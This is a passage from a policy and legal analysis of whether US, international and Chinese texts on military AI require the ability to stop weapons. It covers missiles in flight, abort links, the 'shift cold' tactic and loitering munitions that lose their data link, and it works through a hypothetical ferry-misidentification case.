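| Naval mine that reacts to a ship's sound | No, it excludes mines | Only if the mine uses AI | Yes, if reacting to a sensor counts as selecting a target |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Only if its seeker or guidance uses AI | No, if an operator chose the target |
| Loitering munition | Yes, unless an operator steers it by hand to the end | Yes, if it uses AI to find or recognise targets | Yes, when it chooses the target itself |
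| Automatic gun against incoming missiles | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | Only if it uses AI | Yes |
| Target-recommendation tool | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | Yes | No |
| Supply forecaster | No | Yes | No |

The directive does not apply to the automatic gun's shells, which are unguided munitions, but it does cover the weapon system as a whole, because the gun selects what to shoot at. As an operator-supervised weapon, the gun must let its operators step in. If it follows fixed rules on the speed and direction of radar contacts and contains no AI, this American requirement is the only commitment in force on stopping it, since the Red Cross position and the Geneva text are still proposals.

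A loitering munition's column in the table depends on how it is guided. According to Just Security, operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous because its onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target after the connection failed. If a pilot controlled it until impact, it would be much closer to a manually guided munition, which the directive leaves out. If it searches for its own target, every text in the table that deals with weapons applies.

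The directive sets requirements for a fire-and-forget missile's testing and interface, and for what happens when an engagement goes past its planned limits. The crew must select the target correctly before launch. If the missile uses AI to recognise ships, the 2020 principle also applies.

The recommendation tool, which helps choose whom to kill, and the supply forecaster, which predicts how many spare tyres a regiment will need, fall into the same rows. Every AI text in the table covers both. For the forecaster, it is probably enough that a quartermaster can ignore the prediction and order by hand. The recommendation tool needs much stronger safeguards, but the only basis for requiring them is the word "appropriate" or, in the American case, a principle that treats both tools alike.

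Mines have the least coverage. The five AI texts do not cover a mine without AI, and the directive excludes mines even with AI, although the 2020 principles would then still apply directly. More stop commitments cover a program that any clerk can close than a mine that may be impossible for anyone to reach once it is in the water.

### What wide and narrow texts give up

A text that covers all military AI has to set one rule for both payroll software and missile batteries. Requiring a dependable off switch with a trained operator would burden thousands of harmless programs, while a rule that met only the needs of payroll software would be useless for missiles. The Political Declaration handles this by using "appropriate" and "for example", which leave the choice to each state. The US principles of 2020 avoid those words and promise an ability to disengage or deactivate for all AI, but in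 such general terms that officials had to be told to turn the promise into requirements.

The case for a wide text is still good. Errors often start in software far from any weapon, as they do in the strait, and a text that covers only weapons doesn't apply to that software. A wide text also removes the incentive to argue about labels. Just Security notes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and a text limited to weapon systems gives a company a reason to call its product an assistant. The label hardly matters under the Political Declaration, which covers both weapons and assistants as military AI. Governments that would never accept a common rule on missile controls may also accept a common principle, as the Declaration's endorsements suggest.

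The objection to "appropriate" is that the state under the duty decides what it means. Human Rights Watch makes this objection to the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the department explains neither what level is appropriate nor who will determine it. The objection applies at least as much to the safeguards in Paragraph J. Proportionality does help critics, because a state that admits a failure could sink a ferry will struggle to defend a weak safeguard. But critics need to know what safeguards the state has, and the declaration asks only for "appropriate information" about them.

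A text with a narrower scope can specify what someone has to build. An evaluator can check the directive's deactivation clause by naming a function and watching whether a trained operator at the console can switch it off by the written procedure, which gives a pass or fail result. The department's Michael Horowitz defended this approach when the 2023 edition came out, explaining in Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "lays out requirements" and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the older edition had required reviews without explaining how to get one. In his view, the new edition explained the process.

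The directive's scope is narrow, but its central standard is the same vague "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Human Rights Watch criticises. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. The testable parts of the directive concern displays, procedures and limits on engagements, but whether the operator will have enough time or information to use the deactivation procedure remains a matter of judgment.

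Human Rights Watch also objects that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has played an active part in using armed drones, or to law enforcement and border control. The same type of armed drone could therefore have a mandatory deactivation procedure in one agency and none in another. Only the president or Congress can close this gap, because the department cannot write rules for the CIA.

 

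Congress requires notice of waivers, which partly answers Human Rights Watch's complaint about them. Under a provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the department has 30 days to notify the defence committees, giving the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. The notice may have a classified annex, so the public could learn very little from it.

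Secrecy is the larger problem with calling the directive testable. According to Human Rights Watch, a Defense Department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. After the 2023 update, the department would not say whether that had changed. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The Pentagon may be testing deactivation procedures carefully, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

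### Where US policy stands in December 2026

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force, three months after the deadline for replacing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for the update. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new edition seems to have become public by early December.

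The 2020 principles also appear to stand. The memorandum rescinds an earlier presidential memorandum on AI in national security, but the secretary of defense adopted the principles separately. They are less secure than before, because the memorandum requires the secretary to align all relevant policies with it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

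The memorandum has a requirement that resembles a stop commitment. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is wider than the principles or the directive because it also binds the intelligence agencies. It addresses part of the complaint about the CIA, but it includes none of the directive's procedures for weapons. Monitoring outcomes would also have helped the coastal unit, where every display looked normal and only the results were wrong. But "corrective action" need not include switching anything off, and a software update a month later might satisfy the requirement.

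Those who want to influence the new directive disagree about its scope. CSIS's proposed redefinition would extend the clause on deactivating functions to software that selects targets. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul, but asks the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation belong. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), concerned about the risk to American troops, criticised the compressed deadline and asked how the new edition would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. The current directive covers both kinds of weapon but not targeting recommendations.

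Congress may settle some of this. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that the bill would require methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would be the first written record of the behaviour that triggers the 2020 principle. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the systems work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

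The House committee's version directs the Pentagon to update its own policy on many of the same issues, but is less detailed and more deferential. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put firm rules in the bill. The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. The command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

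## Does the promise reach a missile already in flight?

When the analyst in the coastal unit discovers the ferry error, one anti-ship missile is already heading for a mislabelled ship. Whether the promise to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" applies to that missile depends on what "deployed systems" means. If the phrase means the kinds of equipment a force has in service, the unit keeps the promise by firing no more missiles at ships with the faulty label. If it means every item the force has sent out, somebody must be able to stop the missile in flight. Neither the US Department of Defense nor the Political Declaration defines the phrase.

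### A type in service or a missile in the air

Steene and Jenks provide the best evidence that the promise covers single items in flight. Their example of a safeguard is the self-destruct system of a space-launch vehicle, which destroys one rocket while that model of rocket stays in service. A safeguard under Paragraph J can evidently act on a single object after launch. The trigger also supports this reading, because a missile can hardly "demonstrate" unintended behaviour in storage.

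The example supports only a modest conclusion, though. A space-launch vehicle is not a weapon, no enemy is trying to jam it, and its operators clear the sea and air below its path in advance. Since Paragraph J also allows safeguards that work only during design, a state could build self-destruct into its space rockets, leave it out of its missiles and still comply with it.

Their commentary also contains evidence against including missiles in flight. They point out that Paragraph C covers the development and deployment of military AI "but not use", which other paragraphs address. If deployment and use are different stages, a deployed system is one that a force has brought into service, and firing it is use. The Department of Defense separates the same stages when it applies its AI principles to "design, development, deployment, and use". For weapons, it mostly writes "fielding" for the entry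 into service and "employment" for commanders' use of them. But Directive 3000.09 also allows supervised weapons to defend "operationally deployed" vehicles and vessels, meaning ones out on a mission, so the department's vocabulary alone doesn't settle the question.

The directive's treatment of fire-and-forget missiles suggests that the promise does not reach a missile already in flight. Its glossary counts these missiles as semi-autonomous as long as the crew does what it can to keep everything but the selected targets out of the seeker's view. The crew might wait until other vessels have moved away, choose an approach that avoids a ferry lane, or set the seeker to switch on late. The crew must take these steps before launch, and the department does not require a way to abort the missile afterwards. If the department's principle on disengaging required an abort function on every missile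 with AI on board, the same directive would accept a class of weapon that breaks the principle.

Someone who wants the promise to cover each missile can argue that the glossary only sorts weapons into classes and does not list everything a weapon must be able to do, but the directive's design rules do not mention an operator's abort for such missiles either. The directive does require a weapon in flight to terminate an engagement it cannot complete within the intended limits, unless an operator gives new input. A missile that arrives and finds no ship would have to break off, and it could do so without a data link. This rule would not stop the missile in the strait, because it will find the ferry on time and in the right place.

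"Deployed systems" therefore fits types of equipment in service better than individual missiles. On that reading, the United States has promised to be able to take a type of missile out of use if it does not behave as intended, but not to be able to stop each one it fires.

### What a crew can do after launch

Some forces can still stop some missiles in flight, by different methods. The original version of Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, has no data link. Its target is programmed before the flight, and after release nobody can change the target or order the missile to destroy itself. But it does have a pre-set form of abort. Near the target, the missile compares the view from its infrared camera with stored information. If it cannot find the target and a miss would endanger the surroundings, it flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand.

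With this logic, planners decide in advance that the missile will abort under one condition. The crash point protects people who live near a target that the missile fails to recognise. It does not protect people inside a building that the planners mistook for a headquarters, because the scene will match what the missile was programmed to look for. The coastal unit's ferry error was the same kind of mistake.

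A data link lets people act on information that arrives after launch. Since the Block IV version, the American Tomahawk cruise missile has had a satellite link that lets controllers redirect it to an alternative target or new coordinates, or make it circle while they decide. Controllers can also use a retargeting link to abort a strike, provided they know of an empty place to send the missile.

As a standard precaution, test missiles carry a radio receiver and an explosive charge so that safety officers on the ground can destroy a missile that strays. On 1 November 2023, the US Air Force destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after an anomaly in a test launch from California.

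The best-documented abort in combat is the "shift cold", in which aircrews steer a guided munition away from its target after release. It involves none of the weapons discussed above. Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law*, from February 2018, gives the example of a strike on an enemy leader whom planners expect to be alone. After release, drone video shows civilians walking into the area, and the pilot guides the weapon to a spot where it should hurt nobody. The United States and its partners have used the tactic in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli Air Force uses it too.

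Shift cold works mainly with laser-guided munitions, such as Paveway bombs and the Hellfire missile. An operator in the aircraft, in another aircraft or on the ground holds a laser spot on the target, and the munition steers towards the spot. Moving the spot moves the point of impact. A bomb that follows satellite coordinates typically can't be redirected this way, because the crew enters the point of impact before release.

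Even with a laser, the operator needs live video clear enough to show civilians, and cloud or a weak connection can spoil it. The operator also has to know how valuable the target is and who might be at the new point of impact. A Hellfire often carries a warhead of under 20 pounds and turns quickly, so a small diversion may be enough. A 2,000-pound bomb has a much larger blast, so it must land much farther away, but it has only gravity and a tail kit to move it.

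The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a discussion of post-launch abort to their manual on close air support when they revised the 2009 edition. According to Just Security, the manual calls it "a procedure of last resort" and tells staff not to present it to decision makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. Diverting a weapon in flight can have unpredictable and dangerous results, and crews have very little time to do it. The detailed rules are in special instructions and rules of engagement that are usually classified, so outsiders do not know how often crews have the option.

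Directive 3000.09 excludes laser-guided munitions, the munitions that crews can most readily turn away after launch. Many of the fire-and-forget missiles it does cover cannot be controlled once launched. The directive therefore does not reflect the military's experience with aborts.

### Recalling a ballistic missile

There is no publicly known way to recall an armed intercontinental ballistic missile. The United States treats a launch as irreversible, and other nuclear powers publish less about their missiles. Bombers are the exception among long-range nuclear forces, because their crews can turn back until they release their weapons.

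The destruct charges on test missiles show that a missile can be destroyed after launch, at least early in its flight. The rocket motors burn for only a few minutes. The warhead then separates from the rocket and coasts through space, so a later abort would need a receiver and a charge in the warhead itself. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed equipping nuclear missiles so that their owner could destroy them after an unauthorised launch. The main objection is that an enemy who obtained the code could disarm a country's whole retaliatory force in the air. This risk would also tempt the country to fire early.

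The commitments in AI policies about stopping a system probably do not apply to intercontinental missiles. People set such a missile's target coordinates before launch, and flying to them does not require AI as the Political Declaration defines it.

### How many seconds are left

An abort can work only if the missile can receive the order and the order arrives in time. The time left is the flight time minus the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and transmit the order.

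Suppose the coastal unit fires at a ship 100 km away and the missile flies at 280 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound. The flight takes about 357 seconds. The staff might need 120 seconds to confirm that the label is wrong, 70 seconds to reach the responsible officer and get a decision, and 30 seconds to send the order, for a total of 220 seconds. The missile would then have about 137 seconds and some 38 km left to fly. If the ship is 10 km away and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, it hits after about 33 seconds, while the staff are still checking the label.

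| Shot | Flight time | Left after 220 seconds | Could an abort order reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km at 300 m/s | About 33 s | None | Too late, with or without a link |
| 62 km at 280 m/s | About 220 s | None | Too late, with or without a link |
| 100 km at 280 m/s | About 357 s | About 137 s | Yes, if the missile has a link |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | About 26 minutes | No publicly known way |

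These figures are illustrative, but the method shows the ranges at which a link is useful. For this staff and this missile, a link is useless below about 62 km. If training cut the time the staff needed to 110 seconds, the link would be useful from about 31 km. Practice and a clear chain of command can therefore add as much to the window as equipment does. Nobody can use the ballistic missile's window, although it is by far the longest in the table.

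The calculation also assumes that someone starts checking at launch. If the analyst opens the ferry timetable 100 seconds later, only 37 of the 137 seconds remain, and the missile needs some of them to turn away. Nothing on the crew's displays would prompt an earlier check.

Shift cold works with much shorter flights. According to Just Security, flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon, the height of release and the distance. Crews can do this in time because someone is already watching the target, the person who decides is close to the person who controls the laser, and moving the laser spot is enough to redirect the weapon. A longer flight gives the crew more time to react but also gives civilians more time to wander into the target area.

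### The legal duty to cancel an attack

A duty to stop attacks existed long before any policy on military AI. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection. The same applies if the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack can continue after launch, and Just Security argues that the drafters wrote the provision for people carrying one out.

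The legal trigger in Article 57(2)(b) suits the coastal case much better than "unintended behaviour", the trigger in the AI texts. The missile is working as designed, so it may never show any unintended behaviour. Article 57(2)(b) depends only on what has become apparent about the target, so once the analyst can show that the ship is a ferry, it makes no difference whether the software, an officer or an old map caused the mistake.

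The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I but accepts the substance of this rule. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual lists cancelling or suspending an attack in light of new information as an example of a feasible precaution. In 2016 the department added the case of aircrews who redirect a munition after concerns about civilians arise. Under the manual, subordinates may not call off an attack merely because they disagree with their commander about its proportionality. When they learn something new about expected civilian casualties, they must report it promptly or, in appropriate circumstances, stop the attack themselves.

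Just Security concludes that an attacker must divert a weapon to a safer place if they can do so and see that the harm would otherwise be excessive. The obligation falls on people who control the weapon or have the authority to order the diversion. A crew whose missile has no link cannot comply, and is not at fault merely for that reason. The crew could still warn the ferry by radio, and would surely be legally expected to if there were time.

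It is harder to say whether the law requires a force to have an abort capability. The provisions before Article 57(2)(b) require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, but Article 57(2)(b) itself does not use the word "feasible". In *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis of hypothetical attacks, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) explains feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. It adds that the standard evolves with time and experience.

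This gives some support to a duty to use linked missiles. If the coastal unit has both linked and unlinked missiles in its depot, and either would sink the target, an officer who fires an unlinked one into a lane full of ferries would have to justify that choice. The case for a duty grows stronger as links become common. But the standard depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, and a unit that owns only unlinked missiles cannot choose another kind. Article 57 does not require a state to buy any particular kind. CCDCOE considers a smaller duty, to protect a missile's control system against hacking as far as realistically possible, and concedes that no explicit state practice supports even that.

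The better view, then, is that the law does not require an abort capability, but that checks before launch matter more without one. CCDCOE discusses a state that could have identified its target precisely but relied on flawed intelligence and aimed at a civilian neighbourhood. It finds that such a state could be in breach even if it honestly believed the target was military, though a simple error of judgment would not be enough. The coastal unit could have obtained the ferry timetable before it fired, and a court might well give that more weight than the missing data link.

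Diverting a missile raises its own legal problem, because the missile has to come down somewhere. Just Security treats such a diversion, known as a "shift cold", as a continuation of the original attack, with the same aircraft, weapon and personnel. Otherwise, it argues, the law would punish a pilot for moving a bomb from a crowd to a place with fewer people. CCDCOE disagrees. It describes a state that discovers its missile is about to hit a home and sends it into an empty car park. CCDCOE regards the diversion as both cancelling one attack and starting another, now against a civilian object, so the state appears to break one rule to keep another.

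CCDCOE's reading follows the definition of an attack more closely, but it leads to an odd result, and CCDCOE suggests looking for a defence or rethinking what counts as a civilian object. CCDCOE also points out a weakness in the argument for continuity, which would seem to cover an operator who steers a weapon towards more civilians. The dispute matters less for an anti-ship missile than for a weapon over a city, since planners can usually find a stretch of open water that contains no civilian objects.

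### China's "impossibility for termination"

China includes the inability to abort in its definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its working paper for the Geneva talks (China, 2022) lists five basic characteristics of such weapons: lethality; autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes during the whole task; "impossibility for termination", meaning that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation"; indiscriminate killing; and evolution, meaning that the device learns by itself and exceeds human expectations.

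Taken alone, this criterion would condemn a large part of the world's existing arsenals, including the original Storm Shadow, armed intercontinental missiles, artillery shells and rifle bullets. No military power would agree to give all of those up, and the paper does not propose that. China's next paragraph concerns weapons "with all of the five characteristics" and suggests that states consider following the example of the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* therefore interprets the ban as covering only weapons that meet all five criteria.

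China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", which leaves a little doubt about how to read it. The phrase could mean that other characteristics might also make a weapon unacceptable. It could equally mean that a weapon needs further characteristics before the ban applies, which would narrow the definition even more. The much stronger reading is still that a weapon must have all five characteristics, because the paper recommends a ban only for weapons that do.

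The coastal unit's missile falls outside the definition because a weapon must meet all five criteria. Nobody can terminate the missile's attack, but an officer chose the target, the missile does not kill regardless of conditions, and it learns nothing in flight. It is hard to think of any weapon that would meet all five. A weapon that kills regardless of circumstances would already be unlawful, and few commanders would want one whose abilities grow in ways they cannot foresee. Lawfare called the definition in an earlier Chinese paper, which had nearly the same list, very narrow and warned that a ban on such weapons could implicitly legitimise others. A manufacturer could also exclude a weapon by adding an abort button, since the paper does not say how reliably the button has to work.

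The English wording changed between the two papers. The earlier paper refers to having "no way to terminate the device", and the 2022 paper to having no way to terminate "the operation". The difference may only be a matter of translation. If it was deliberate, it matters for missiles, because a commander can end an operation by firing no more of them even though one is still in flight.

### Should every missile have an abort link?

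A government could go further than the existing texts and require abort links by law. Engineers would first object that an enemy who expects an attack will try to jam the radio link. Designers then have to decide what the missile does when it receives no signal. If it aborts, the enemy can use a jammer to defeat every missile. If it continues, the owner may lose the ability to abort without knowing it. Continuing is the sensible choice for most weapons. A missile with a jammed link is then no more dangerous than one without a link, which fairly answers the objection as long as commanders do not count on being able to abort when they approve a strike.

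Hijacking is more serious, because it could make matters worse than having no link. In one of CCDCOE's hypothetical incidents, a defending state hacks into the network of an incoming missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood of the state that fired it. In another, both sides struggle for control until the missile crashes among civilians, and investigators cannot establish who was steering. The Department of Defense already requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that intruders could cause. A stronger protection is to build the link so that it can only make the missile disarm itself or fly to a fixed crash point. A hijacker could then disable the missile but not aim it. That would be acceptable for an ordinary anti-ship missile, but not for a nuclear force, whose owner fears that an enemy could disable its missiles.

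The cost of links would fall mostly on cheap, short-range weapons, which would gain the least from them. In the calculation above, a link on a missile with a range of 10 km has no benefit. If the extra expense led a force to buy fewer guided weapons and fire more unguided shells, civilians could end up worse off. One answer is to require links only for missiles whose flight normally lasts longer than staff need to react. That rule would need a measured reaction time, which a force would have to get from realistic drills.

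Blowing up a missile in flight also scatters fuel, metal and perhaps live explosive under its path, and diverting it moves the explosion elsewhere. Just Security notes that planners can choose safe points in advance when they have time and good intelligence, but that they often have neither in a fast-moving fight or over a town. Diversion can also shift the harm to different people. If an operator diverts a weapon to save friendly troops and expects to kill civilians at the new point, Just Security would treat the troops' lives as the military advantage rather than simply compare the numbers. These problems are smaller over the strait, and a long-range anti-ship missile is probably the best candidate for a compulsory link. A unit that fires only at short range would protect the ferries better by checking its target list against the timetable before each launch.

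## What does it require of loitering munitions, which search before they strike?

The coastal unit's missile reaches its ship within minutes, but the two loitering munitions may circle over the strait for an hour before they attack anything. For most of that hour no attack is under way, so an operator who hears about the ferry error can order the munitions to stop looking for landing ships without having to find a safe place for them to explode.

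Once a loitering munition has found a ship, a dive from 600 metres at 40 metres per second takes 15 seconds. The staff in the earlier calculation needed 220 seconds to confirm the error and send an order, so a warning from shore helps only while the munition is still searching. During the dive, only an operator who is already watching the munition's video can react in time.

### Ways to stop a munition in the air

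An operator can call off an attack run. The munition pulls up and goes back to circling, and the operator can then send it at the same ship again or at another one. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises this function as a "wave-off". The company's description applies to a weapon with a working link and does not cover how often the order gets through near an enemy jammer.

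As a milder step, the coastal operator could move a munition's search area ten kilometres north, away from the ferry route. The munition would still be armed and have its faulty library of ship types, so the move would protect only the ferries that stay on their usual route.

The operator can also end the flight by ditching the munition in open water or, if the model can land safely, ordering it back to base. Ditching is closest to what most people mean by "deactivate", while a wave-off is "disengage" in the sense of breaking off an attack.

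All these orders need a connection to the munition. Without one, the only way to stop it is to let its time limit expire, and a ferry may cross the search area before then.

Some loitering munitions attack without any connection to an operator. The force that launches an Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar emitters, cannot call off its attack. According to published descriptions, the Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting, so an enemy crew can stop the attack by switching the radar off. If the Harpy finds no radar in time, it destroys itself over a preset area.

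A munition from the Turkish company STM is the best-known disputed case. Just Security describes its use in Libya without a data link and notes that STM rejects the label "fully autonomous". STM's product descriptions list mission-abort and emergency self-destruct functions, but an operator can't abort the mission from the console if the crew launched the munition without a link.

### The directive's rule on time and area

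A rule in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 fits loitering munitions better than the general promise to disengage or deactivate. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues.

People set the limits before launch, and the department gives no figures for them. A commander may intend a weapon to search one anchorage for ten minutes or the whole strait for ten hours, and either would satisfy the rule. But there must be some limit. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

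The 2023 edition added the limit on area, which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts as an improvement. The 2012 edition limited only time. The lack of an area limit matters little for a missile that flies straight to its target, but a loitering munition flying at 30 metres per second covers 108 km in an hour. A time limit alone would let it fly from the strait into a harbour in another country.

In flight, the munition has to detect when it cannot finish within the limits. A clock is enough for the time limit, but the area limit requires the munition to measure its own position. An enemy who jams the data link will often also jam satellite navigation, and a munition that has drifted off course may leave the permitted area while its computer still calculates a position inside it. The time limit is therefore more dependable under jamming.

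A munition that reaches a limit while its link works can ask for instructions. Under the rule, the operator may then end the attack or extend it, for example by granting another ten minutes or a larger area. If the link has failed, the munition cannot receive operator input and must end the attack. The department does not mention lost links in this clause, but this requirement follows from the wording.

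The rule takes effect when a munition cannot finish within the limits, so losing the link does not trigger it by itself. A munition that loses contact halfway through its allotted time may still be able to finish, and the rule then allows it to keep searching and to strike.

The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons too. If the coastal crew sends a munition after one particular ship and the munition cannot find it in time, the munition must break off. It may not attack a similar ship nearby instead.

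It is less certain how firmly the rule binds developers. Under the 2012 edition, testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons stay within their limits. The 2023 edition requires only that these measures provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of that phrase in the new edition and none in the old one.

Before formal development of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its design follows the rule on time and area. The checklist for the second review, before fielding, does not repeat this requirement and relies on general tests under realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous loitering munitions do not go through either review, so their compliance with the rule depends on ordinary testing.

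### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. They had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition does not contain this clause.

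The old clause was a condition for skipping the senior review. Removing it had a limited effect because the new edition has a similar but more general condition. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons now covers only those with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs approval unless another exemption applies.

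Developers have still lost a useful clause, which specified what a weapon must not do when an enemy jams it. They must now work this out from the definitions in the new edition. Someone who programs a munition to "continue the mission" after losing contact may not realise that this adds an autonomous mode.

In another respect, the 2023 edition makes more weapons dependent on a communications link. Under the old edition, supervised autonomous weapons could skip the review only if they defended bases or vehicles with people present. Scharre explains that people on the spot could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new edition extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If loitering munitions protect a drone boat, the operator can intervene only through the link, and an enemy who jammed it would remove the human supervision that justified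 the exemption.

### A munition jammed at minute 20

Suppose the coastal crew launches a munition with 60 minutes' endurance and orders it to search the strait for landing ships throughout its flight. The enemy jams the link at minute 20. At minute 25 the analyst finds the ferry error and the operator sends an order to stop, which does not get through. At minute 35 a ferry enters the search area. Whether the munition strikes the ferry depends on how it is programmed to respond to a lost link.

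If the munition continues, it can fly for another 40 minutes and 72 km, and it will probably label the ferry a landing ship and dive at it. It would still comply with the directive's rule on time and area, because the attack would fall within the hour and area the commander intended. Because the crew sent it after a type of ship, it is an autonomous weapon and should have passed the senior review. Reviewers must check that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and they might have rejected this response for use in a strait full of ferries.

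A munition returning to a base 24 km away needs a little over 13 minutes, so if it turned back at once it would land at about minute 34. It could also stop attacking immediately but keep circling until minute 46, the latest it can leave and still get home, in case the link recovers. Returning is also risky because the unit's air-defence launcher, in automatic mode, may fire at a drone that approaches the base without radio contact.

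Ditching the munition in empty water avoids that danger but leaves a live warhead in the sea, where a fishing crew may catch it in a net. Self-destruction leaves no complete warhead and gives the enemy little to study, but fragments fall on whatever is below, and the munition may be above the ferry lane when the link fails.

| Programmed response | Time and area rule (2023) | Lost-communications clause (2012) | 2020 AI principle, applied to this munition | Red Cross proposal |
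|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the search | Met, if it stops at minute 60 | Not met, so senior review needed | Not met after minute 20 | Not met |
| Return to base | Met | Met | Met by an automatic stop | Probably met |
| Ditch in open water | Met | Met | Met by an automatic stop | Probably met |
| Self-destruct | Met | Met | Met by an automatic stop | Probably met |

The 2020 column is based on reading the promise to disengage or deactivate as covering each munition. If the promise covers only types of equipment in service, even continuing the search would comply. Under the Political Declaration, a state could defend any of the four responses as an "appropriate" safeguard, though the first would be hard to defend over a ferry route. The White House summary of the June 2026 memorandum adds "steerable" to the requirement that AI be controllable, and a jammed munition that continues its search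 is neither steerable nor controllable.

The texts do not help a designer choose between returning, ditching and self-destructing, although the choice matters to everyone on the water below.

The munition must also determine whether it has lost the link. Radio contact often drops out briefly, for example behind a headland, so the designer sets a waiting period before the programmed response begins. If that period is 30 seconds and the enemy jams the link at the start of a 15-second dive, the munition hits the ship before the response begins. Alternatively, the munition can be programmed to continue its dive only while the operator's signal keeps arriving. This design protects the ferry best but is the easiest for an enemy to defeat, because jamming the signal stops the attack.

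### Drones that finish the attack alone

A drone's radio link is most likely to fail during the final approach, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the jammers protecting the target are most effective at close range. Engineers have therefore written software that takes over for the last part of the attack.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. Such weapons still have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled pilots.

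Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described something similar after it attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It said some of its drones lost their signal and switched to AI, which followed a planned route to the target. The warhead then went off automatically. This is the attacker's own account, but the design is plausible because the targets were parked aircraft whose positions planners could find in advance.

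Other countries are working on similar weapons. An article from the National Defense University, a US military university, reports that Russia has emphasised loitering munitions with autonomous targeting functions. According to Transformer, China is training autonomous drones, and the American Replicator programme is developing them to help defend Taiwan. These reports show that countries are investing in such weapons, but not how well the weapons work. Transformer considers none of the weapons it discusses fully autonomous, because people still take part at some point in the kill chain. Often this is because of hardware limits, but sometimes it is "just" a software choice.

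When a drone homes in on a target chosen by an operator, a promise to stop it through a link holds only until the operator hands over control. After that, like a fire-and-forget missile, the drone can't be stopped. In the strait, an operator who trusted the software's label and selected the ferry could not correct the mistake after handing over control.

The software can also make new mistakes after the handover. If a ferry passes in front of the landing ship that the operator selected, the drone may lock on to the ferry instead. As with the missile, the directive's rule on time and area would not prevent this. An operator with a working link would see the ferry on the video and could call off the attack.

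Letting a munition finish the last part of an attack on its own gives up much less control than letting it continue a search without a link. Nobody can intervene for perhaps 15 seconds when it is finishing an attack on a ship that a person chose, compared with 40 minutes when it is looking for any ship of a certain type. A policy that treats both as "autonomy after loss of link" would either forbid too much or allow too much.

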